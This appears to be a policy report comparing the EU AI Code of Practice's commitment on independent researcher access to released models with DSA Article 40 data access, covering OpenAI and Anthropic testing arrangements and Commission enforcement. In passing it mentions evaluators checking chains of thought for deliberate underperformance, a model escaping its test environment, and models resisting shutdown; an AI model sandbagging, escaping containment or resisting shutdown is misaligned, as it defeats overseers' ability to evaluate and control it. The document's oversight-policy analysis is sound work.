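- Independent organisations apply their own tests to early versions of a model. For GPT‑5, these covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.
- Methodology reviewers check OpenAI's own tests and the conclusions it draws from them.
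- Subject specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field and rate how much it helps.

Some of the independent organisations received much of the access that Measure 3.5 provides for, but before release rather than after. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested models with and without safety mitigations. Several others could read the models' chains of thought directly, which let them look for signs that a model was deliberately performing badly. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results, which the access commitment does not require.

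The methodology review concerned gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this experiment, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining its methods and results instead. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Measure 3.5 does not entitle evaluators to such a reply, but signatories could provide one with little effort.

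For the third kind of work, OpenAI gave specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own biological scenarios when it assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This is useful evidence for later applicants because the Code requires access to a helpful-only version only if one exists, and OpenAI evidently had one for these two assessments. OpenAI has also shown that it can give outsiders such a version under strict security.

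OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or credits, though some decline. No payment depends on the results. These terms fit the Code's definition of independence as long as the assessor does not rely on the income.

The publication terms are much less suitable for the access commitment. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published work after such a review, so the requirement does not prevent all publication, but it lets a company decide what assessors may publish about its own product.

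One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its account requires written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential. A model counts as non-public if the company has not released that version to the general public by the proposed publication date. Helpful-only versions are normally never released to the public, so findings from them would remain confidential unless OpenAI agreed to release them. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality from noncommercial research on the publicly available version, and from other information after two years unless it is a trade secret.

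OpenAI presents the excerpts as terms for testing before deployment, so they do not breach Measure 3.5. But OpenAI could not use the first excerpt for evaluators under the access commitment, because it would give the company a veto, whereas the Code normally allows only a delay of 30 business days. Two years would also be far too long for most findings about a commercial model.

### Evaluators inside the company

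Since October 2026, six employees of the evaluator METR have worked inside Anthropic with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside leading AI companies.

| | How evaluators get in | What they can study | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access commitment | By applying under published criteria | Released models, including the least protected versions | The evaluator, after a delay of normally up to 30 business days |
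| OpenAI's external testing | By OpenAI's invitation | Mainly models before release | OpenAI must approve |
| METR at Anthropic | By agreement between the two | Models and internal systems | METR, subject to limited redactions |

An embedded evaluator can examine things that an outside researcher never sees, such as how a company's staff use an unreleased model. This can expose dangers long before customers encounter them. But a company can host only a few such teams, and it will choose organisations that it knows and trusts. A linguist who wants to test whether a chatbot manipulates people in Latvian has little chance of being embedded at Anthropic, but would need only an API account, the right model version and freedom to publish.

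Embedding and open applications therefore serve different purposes, and offering one does not amount to offering the other. Embedded evaluators who also test a signatory's released models could count towards the "adequate number" that Measure 3.5 requires if they met the definition of independence and had the promised access. The signatory would still need published criteria, and a handful of people from one organisation could hardly cover every risk.

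### Outside comparisons concentrate on the period before release

Measure 3.5 applies after release, but comparisons of AI companies often focus on what happens before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies, using one model from each. The models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT‑5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok‑4, all from signatories of the Safety and Security chapter, and Llama 4 from Meta, which has not signed.

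The indicator quotes Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code as the relevant standard, so it concerns the outside evaluators who take part in a full risk assessment. A company could do well on it and still reject every researcher who applied after launch. The indicator is also a limited guide to compliance with the Code because it omits Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI.

Access before release is often poor as well. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous and less certain. Companies engaged these evaluators themselves to help with an important decision, so there is little reason to expect better access for independent researchers who apply after release, although those researchers do not have to finish before a launch date.

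### The Commission's difficulty in getting access

In spring 2026, the Commission itself could not get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model it wanted to examine. Anthropic had given a limited group of organisations access to the model, whose cyber capabilities worried European officials. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office had discussed the matter with Anthropic but still had no access by the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 May. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

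The Commission had little leverage because its enforcement powers did not begin until August. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. LaCasse, citing Politico, reports that AI Office officials thought the office had too few staff and too little authority to deal with a major crisis.

George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. He presented the offer as a way to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. Access for defence may not be enough to test how dangerous a model is, and voluntary offers let the company choose which model to share, with whom and when.

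Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said at the hearing that she hoped Anthropic would have taken every precaution to adhere to the Code if and when it released Mythos "to the general public". Her remark does not commit the Office to the view that the Code's commitments on released models apply only after a release to the general public, which would exclude models sold only to selected customers. Guidance from the Office on when these commitments start to apply would help signatories and researchers applying for access.

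### Powers and fines since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. It can also restrict a model's access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the AI Act the higher of the two applies, which is the 3% figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

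The Commission cannot fine a signatory for breaking Measure 3.5, since that is not in itself a breach of the Act. But it can fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A signatory that has given no researchers access may therefore face a greater risk of a fine if it claims in its answer to have a working access programme than if it says it has none.

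Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. A unit of that size cannot repeatedly test every version of every advanced model for every risk. It would benefit more than a larger regulator from reliable findings by independent researchers, so it has a practical reason to check whether signatories give those researchers access.

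### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

The other set concerned the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. Measure 3.5 connects the last two subjects. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, relaying a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. According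 to that report, the Commission considered the information they had volunteered about the summer's security incidents insufficient.

The order of events is uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* links the requests sent to the two companies to advice from the scientific panel, which Virkkunen had called to a meeting on 9 October. Either the Office sent a second round of requests after the meeting, or one of the accounts has the order wrong. Punto Informatico also calls the matter an investigation, whereas Mondaq describes requests for information as a step before formal compliance proceedings. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had neither found a breach of the Act nor imposed a sanction.

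The requests do not show that the Office is checking the access commitment. "External evaluations" may refer only to tests before release, especially since some of the incidents happened during such tests. The questions are not public. Still, a company that has to explain how it monitors released models would find it hard not to mention whether independent researchers have access to them.

The companies may dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and legal experts cited in the press think this exclusion applies. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico writes that this broad interpretation could trigger the first legal battles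 between the Commission and the companies.

A win for the companies would not change the access commitment, because it applies only to models already on the market. The dispute matters more for evaluators who test a model before release, since the outcome could determine whether the Office can examine what went wrong in their work.

### What the AI Office could ask next

Martino Lena argues that access to models will not be enough for the Office. Providers decide for themselves what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose that they made these decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is somewhat too broad for signatories of the Code, which have to justify to the Office why they consider a risk acceptable and how they set their safety margins, though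 the public sees much less of this reasoning.

The same approach would work well for researcher access, where signatories also make important choices out of public view. The Office's proposal for scoring evaluators covers their qualifications and independence, but not how many of them a company admits. The Office could use Article 91 to ask each signatory how many applications it received, why it refused any, how long it took to reply, and which model versions it provided. If a company had received no applications, the Office could ask where researchers were supposed to send them.

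## Comparison with platform data access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a legal route to data from large online platforms, with an official portal, published conditions and deadlines. This route, set out in Article 40, is the closest parallel in EU law to the Code's access commitment, and its record shows how companies behave when access is compulsory. Since August 2026, Article 40 has also covered a major AI product, ChatGPT.

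Article 40 applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, which are Commission-designated services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a national regulator to order access to non-public data under Article 40(4), or ask the company directly for data that is publicly visible on its service under Article 40(12).

### Non-public data

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises the DSA in that country. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, but the coordinator where the platform has its EU base decides. Most of the designated services are based in Ireland, as the law firm Matheson notes, so most decisions fall to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

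Applicants must meet the seven conditions in Article 40(8), which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces in full. They must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent from commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and describe how they will do so;
- show that the data and the time frame are necessary and proportionate;
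- use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable period after the research ends.

A research organisation is normally a university or another non-profit body whose main purpose is research. DSA Recital 97 extends the term to civil society organisations that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. An applicant who meets all seven conditions becomes a "vetted researcher", but only for the project in the application.

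The rest of the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a binding act that supplements the DSA. It dates from July 2025 and took effect on 29 October 2025. Its examples of data that researchers can request include histories of what users saw and clicked, the data behind personalised recommendations, results of tests on new features, and records of content moderation. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data that the catalogues omit.

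If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the start and end dates for access and the technical and legal conditions. For example, the platform might send the data to the researchers or let them work in a secure computing environment that the data never leave. The coordinator also publishes a summary of the request on the portal.

The platform can ask for an amendment only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. According to the delegated act's recitals, a commercial objection may justify stricter conditions but not automatic refusal. A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's answer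 can ask for mediation, at its own expense.

The steps for an application on Monday 11 January 2027 would take at most this long, ignoring public holidays and extensions:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days | 3 May |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days | 18 May |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 2 June |
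| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 9 June |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 7 July |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 1 September |

A platform that used every step and supplied nothing in the meantime could therefore delay access for almost eight months. The coordinator can shorten the delay by refusing mediation, which is voluntary and cannot bind it. But it can also take longer than 80 working days to process the application if it explains why and sets a new date.

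These procedures let the platform contest the coordinator's decision through amendment and mediation, but researchers may join a mediation only if the coordinator invites them. Rejected applicants are entitled to reasons, but neither Article 40 nor the delegated act gives them a right of appeal, so they have to rely on whatever remedies national law offers against the regulator.

### Publicly accessible data

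Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible material on the service, such as posts and comments. Researchers can read this material without permission, but a study of an election may need millions of posts, and platforms often block automated collection. Article 40(12) requires the platform to provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

Applicants do not have to belong to a research organisation or promise to publish. They must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that their request is necessary and proportionate. The platform decides whether they meet these conditions, so this route is more like the Code's access commitment than the regulator's route is.

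The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research service, advises researchers in its *FAQs* (2025) to notify a Digital Services Coordinator or the Commission if a platform refuses them access. The Commission does not rule on individual refusals, but it uses the complaints to judge whether a platform is systematically breaking the law.

### What researchers have obtained so far

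The regulator's route has produced very little. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal became available. The team received the Irish regulator's rejection on 19 February 2026, around 80 working days later. The application failed five of the seven conditions, although two members had taken part in an earlier pilot on data access at the European Research Council. One case cannot show whether the application was weak or the standard too strict, but it suggests that experienced applicants did not know what the regulator expected.

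By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and the subjects included AI features. The coordinators were still assessing the applications and writing guidance for applicants. At about the same time, Matheson reported that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to request data for researchers. Searches found no later approval.

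In one of the earliest applications, made the week the new rules took effect, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that appear above search results. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the summary. Only Google has complete figures, and testing the underlying model would not reveal them. The outcome of the request is not public.

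Article 40(12) has been in force since 2023, and the Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to public data. AliExpress offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in June 2025. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the duty. Preliminary findings do not establish an infringement, because the Commission issues them before the company has fully responded.

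The case against X went furthest. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million for three infringements, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), citing the decision, reports that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. The access X offered matched a commercial service open to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

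### Researchers in court

Researchers have also enforced the duty themselves. On 17 February 2026, a court in Berlin ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International (DRI) access to public data through its API until 30 June, without quota limits, for a study of risks around the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues conclude from the ruling that Article 40(12) gives researchers an individual right that they can enforce, and that they can sue in the country where they are based.

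DRI had lost an earlier case against X over research on elections in Germany. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, normally within one to two months, and the court found that DRI had waited too long. A researcher who spends months answering a platform's follow-up questions can therefore lose the chance of an urgent order, and a judgment after a full trial would probably arrive long after the election being studied.

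The Berlin ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but it still puts researchers in a much stronger position than the Code does. Evaluators are not parties to the Code and can sue a signatory with confidence only if they have a contract.

### X's promised changes

On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's revised plan for ending the infringement. X promised to give eligible researchers free API access with generous volumes of data, and to process applications faster. It will also have to make clear in its terms of service that these researchers are not prohibited from scraping (automatically collecting) public data.

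Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, calls the plan a milestone but doubts that it will last. The Commission has disclosed few details, and X may have offered the changes mainly to avoid daily penalties. He cites a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. None of its applicants to X had received direct access, and several had faced long rounds of further questions. Researchers are probably more likely to report an application that went badly, so the 4.7% in the Commission's decision is the better measure of X's practice.

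The national coordinators' joint board also found the proposed changes only partially adequate, and considered the audit measures and the plan as a whole insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The Commission then clarified several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan. An independent audit will follow, and X must implement its recommendations in full.

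By then, the duty will have applied to X for more than three years. During that time, X was able to turn away nearly everyone who asked for access, despite a binding law and the threat of large fines.

### The two schemes side by side

| | Code, Measure 3.5 | DSA, Article 40(4) | DSA, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary commitment by signatories | Binding law for designated services | Binding law for designated services |
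| Who decides | The signatory | The coordinator in the platform's country | The platform |
| Who may apply | People and organisations independent of the signatory that meet its criteria | Members of research organisations who are independent from commercial interests | Researchers who are independent from commercial interests |
| What they get | Released models, chains of thought, versions with the fewest safeguards | Non-public data | Data publicly accessible on the service |
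| Permitted purposes | Monitoring a model's systemic risks after release | Studying systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them | Studying systemic risks in the EU |
| Refusal and appeal | No right to reasons, no deadline, no appeal | Reasons within 80 working days unless extended; no special appeal for researchers | Complaint to a coordinator or the Commission; court action |
| Cost | Free | Article 40 sets no price rule | Article 40 sets no price rule; X has promised free access |
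| Legal protection | Promise of no legal or technical retaliation, on five conditions | No express ban on retaliation; the coordinator decides on early termination | No express ban on retaliation |
| Publication | Allowed, after a delay of normally up to 30 business days | Required, free of charge, within a reasonable period | No duty to publish |
| Sanctions | No fine for breaking the measure itself | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

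### Who decides and who may apply

A coordinator has no commercial interest in avoiding a critical study. It must justify a refusal, and a platform that dislikes the applicants cannot choose others. Under the Code, however, the company whose model is being studied selects the evaluators.

An independent decision can be slow, though. Under the Code, a willing signatory could admit a researcher within a week, while the DSA gives the coordinator 16 weeks before the platform sees the request. That delay may be tolerable for a historical study of recommendations, but if a company will replace its model in six months, the delay uses up much of the period in which the findings are useful.

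The DSA's criteria are in some ways more restrictive than the Code's. A freelance security researcher can be an evaluator under Measure 3.5 but cannot become a vetted researcher without joining a research organisation. The same goes for many journalists and for commercial testing firms, which do much of the outside evaluation of AI models.

The DSA has a stricter rule on conflicts of interest than the Code, which lets a firm that depends on a signatory's competitor qualify as independent. Article 40(8) of the DSA requires researchers to be independent from commercial interests in general, and the delegated act applies this to any such interest relevant to the project. A study of one AI company funded by its main rival should therefore fail the test. The check is light, since a coordinator may accept the researchers' own declaration, but applicants must also state the source, amount and duration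 of their funding.

### Data about use and a model to test

Model access and platform data access cannot replace each other, because an evaluator can use a model to try things that no user has yet tried, while a vetted researcher can use platform data to find out what users have actually done.

Take a study of whether a chatbot misleads voters. By testing the model, researchers find that 4% of its answers to questions about how to vote contain a serious error. Usage data show that people in one country asked three million such questions in the month before an election. Together the two figures suggest about 120,000 misleading answers:

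3,000,000 × 0.04 = 120,000

With the usage data alone, the researchers could count the questions and perhaps check a sample of answers, but they could not easily test whether a different wording or a new safeguard would have prevented the errors.

The DSA also removes one obstacle to sharing usage data. A signatory that declines to share data about users' conversations under the Code can cite privacy law. According to the delegated act's recitals, a reasoned request under the DSA creates a legal obligation, which gives the platform a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation to process data, including sensitive data, as needed to provide it. The coordinator can protect users by requiring a secure environment or by approving only data that the research needs.

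The two schemes also cover different risks. The DSA's list includes illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, the protection of minors and well-being. The Code concentrates on four extreme risks. The lists overlap most on harmful manipulation, since a model that changes voters' beliefs can affect an election. Article 40 is of little use for studying whether a model would resist being shut down.

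### Protection from retaliation under the DSA

Article 40 and the delegated act have no equivalent of the Code's express promise not to retaliate legally or technically. Vetted researchers get some of the same protection from the procedure. If someone claims that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, the coordinator investigates, hears the researcher and decides whether to end their access. The platform may not restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research, or add its own conditions on handling personal data, unless the reasoned request provides for them.

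This protects access to the data during the project, but researchers still face other risks. Article 40 does not expressly prevent a platform from suing a vetted researcher over a critical article or closing the researcher's ordinary account. Researchers who use Article 40(12) are more exposed, because the platform controls their access from the start. X's promised change to its terms on scraping would help by removing a possible ground for legal action.

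The Code also places tighter limits on how a company may use researchers' work. A signatory may use results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The delegated act has no equivalent rule, even though a platform that runs the secure environment in which vetted researchers analyse its data will hold logs of their activity. The act requires these logs so that the operator can verify and audit the work.

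The DSA's rules on publication are more favourable to researchers than the Code's. Vetted researchers must make their results public, and Article 40 gives platforms no right to delay them. That is reasonable for most platform data, because findings about what teenagers saw on a social network, for example, do not help anyone attack it, but some delay makes more sense for a working jailbreak. A coordinator can still include a non-disclosure agreement in the access conditions, so researchers should check that it covers only the data and leaves them free to report their findings.

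### ChatGPT under both sets of rules

A company can fall under both the Digital Services Act and the Code. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, including access for researchers. It has also signed the Code, so its models come under the Code's access commitment.

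ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026. That is more than three times the threshold.

Lawyers had debated whether a chatbot could be a search engine, since it usually writes an answer instead of listing links. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars, argued in February that the DSA's definition covers results in any format. The Commission took a similar view. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries partly by searching the web (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

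It is less clear whether the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the designation decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. It compares ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. If ChatGPT were treated the same way, the duties would not cover its ordinary chat function.

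There is also a good argument for including the chat function. The DSA requires a search engine to assess risks from the design and functioning of its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may be one. The same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched the web, and a user can get both kinds of answer in one conversation. A study of how ChatGPT chooses sources would make little sense if researchers could see only part of that conversation. The Commission's powers of investigation also extend to related systems where applicable, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*.

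### What data the designation would open

Coimisiún na Meán would decide on applications for ChatGPT's non-public data. Judging by the examples in the delegated act, researchers could ask how often answers cite particular publishers, how many users follow the links, how results changed when OpenAI tested a new search feature, or how its moderation rules have developed. For risks covered by the DSA, they could also ask how many requests ChatGPT's safeguards blocked. Evaluators under Measure 3.5 have no right to any of this information.

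OpenAI might reply that some of this is not "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and argues that platforms exploit this gap by limiting "data" to predefined, aggregated and anonymised datasets. The examples in the delegated act count against this narrow reading, because they include individual users' histories and records of moderation systems. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it had already deleted the conversations, since lack of access to the data is one of the two grounds for an amendment.

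Even on a broad reading of Article 40, a researcher could hardly use it to make OpenAI run prompts on a helpful-only version of a model, and would still need the Code for that. Although a model's parameters are technically data, Article 40 concerns access to data through interfaces such as databases and APIs, and the delegated act's examples are all records of a service and its users.

The route for public data raises an unusual problem for ChatGPT, because most of what it shows is visible only to the person who asked. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This clearly includes pages anyone can open, but it is uncertain whether it includes answers generated only when someone enters a question.

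Article 40(12) is best read as allowing researchers to collect answers from ChatGPT's search function in bulk. OpenAI could argue that producing new answers is a service and not access to existing data. But a conventional search engine also assembles its results page only when someone searches, and Article 40(12) would mean very little for search engines if it excluded their results. Researchers would get something close to free black-box access to the marketed product, backed by a binding law, but they would not see hidden chains of thought or have any safeguards reduced.

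Researchers who need both usage data and a model with fewer safeguards will have to apply to a regulator for the data and to OpenAI for the model, under different criteria. A university group without commercial funding should be able to meet both sets. Timing will be the difficulty, because OpenAI may have replaced the model by the time the data arrive.

Other companies may also fall under both the Code and the DSA. Google has signed the Code, and AlgorithmWatch has already used the DSA to ask about the AI summaries in Google Search. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that providers of other AI assistants with live web search will study the designation closely, because the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what its provider calls it. A provider that sells access to its model only to businesses, or whose chatbot has fewer than 45 million monthly users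 in the EU, would remain outside the DSA however dangerous its model.

### The case for a statutory right to test models

The DSA gives access to platform data to regulators in Article 40(1) and to researchers in Articles 40(4) and 40(12). The AI Act gives access to models only to regulators, in Article 92. EU legislators could amend it to give qualified researchers a legal right to test released models with systemic risk.

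A statutory right of access like Article 40's would apply to every provider, including Meta, which has not signed the Code, and would still bind signatories that left it. It would also give rejected researchers someone to complain to. DRI got its data from X because a court could order X to comply, whereas nobody can order a signatory to reply if it ignores an application under the Code.

X's record also supports backing deadlines with penalties. The company promised eligible researchers free access only after it was fined and faced the prospect of daily penalties. Even companies that support research in principle have a reason to postpone it when engineers are busy or the findings are likely to be awkward. Penalties for missing a deadline make it costly to leave applications unanswered.

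A statutory right would also let lawmakers choose who decides which researchers get access. If an authority made that decision under published rules, a company could not fill its quota with friendly groups, and researchers would have less reason to soften a report in the hope of being chosen again.

### The case against

Article 40's own record is the strongest evidence against copying it. Seven months after the regulator's route opened, 49 applications were still under assessment and no researcher was known to have received data. Under a similar procedure for AI models, researchers would often get access to a model only when few people still used it. The route for public data was supposed to be faster, but X showed that a platform can obstruct it for years.

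A mistake could also do more damage. Leaked data can violate people's privacy, but a helpful-only model could assist an attack. The authority approving applicants would need expertise in biological weapons or cybersecurity as well as in research ethics. National media regulators rarely have that expertise, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. A platform's grounds for objecting under Article 40(5) would also be insufficient, because they cover the security of the service and confidential information but not danger to the public.

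Cost is a weaker objection. Running a large model for researchers costs more than giving them a copy of existing data. But all the coordinators together had received only 49 applications by May 2026. If one AI company received that many, and each needed $21,000 worth of model use, as in the earlier example of a cyberattack study, the total at list price would be about $1 million, which the leading providers can afford. A law could cap the allowance per study and give smaller companies public support.

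A legal right of access for other researchers might also make some companies less generous to the testers they invite. OpenAI and Anthropic already give selected testers more than the Code requires, including internal test results and, in METR's case, access to internal systems. A company that faced fines might have its lawyers define the minimum and offer only that. This risk is real but easy to exaggerate, because companies would still benefit from invited testing, for example by finding faults before their customers do.

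A right of access to AI models would also meet political resistance. Marsh and Seiling describe how Republicans in the US House of Representatives published the Commission's decision about X and presented it as secret censorship, although the part on researchers concerned only data that was already public. Most leading AI companies are American, and a right to test their models without safeguards would be a larger demand than access to public data.

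### A design that avoids the main problems

The objections apply mostly to the versions with the fewest safeguards, while many useful studies need only the marketed version. Lawmakers could therefore keep the DSA's two access routes but adapt each to AI models.

Researchers would apply directly to the provider for access to the marketed version and its chains of thought. The law would set the conditions, the provider would have perhaps 20 business days to reply with reasons, and a court could order access. An authority would not have to examine each application, so its staffing would matter less. X's behaviour shows that the deadline and the right to sue would both be essential.

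An authority would vet applicants for access to the least protected version. The AI Office is the natural choice because it already supervises the providers, though it would need more staff or help from national AI safety institutes. The provider could object on grounds of public safety as well as security and confidentiality, but would have to propose a workable alternative, such as testing on its premises. The authority's approval of a group could cover later models of the same kind, so the group would not have to reapply after every release.

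The Code would add what Article 40 lacks: free access, the non-retaliation commitment, the ban on training models on test data without permission, and a short, fixed period for fixing dangerous flaws before publication. The DSA's requirement that researchers be affiliated with a research organisation should apply, if at all, only to access to the least protected version of a model. Otherwise it would exclude independent security researchers and specialist testing firms, who have found many of the known flaws in AI models.

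Researchers with a right of this kind would still not be able to see how people use a model. The law would need a separate duty to provide usage data, like the one Article 40 already imposes for ChatGPT's search function. Coimisiún na Meán's first decisions on applications for ChatGPT data will show how far that duty extends.
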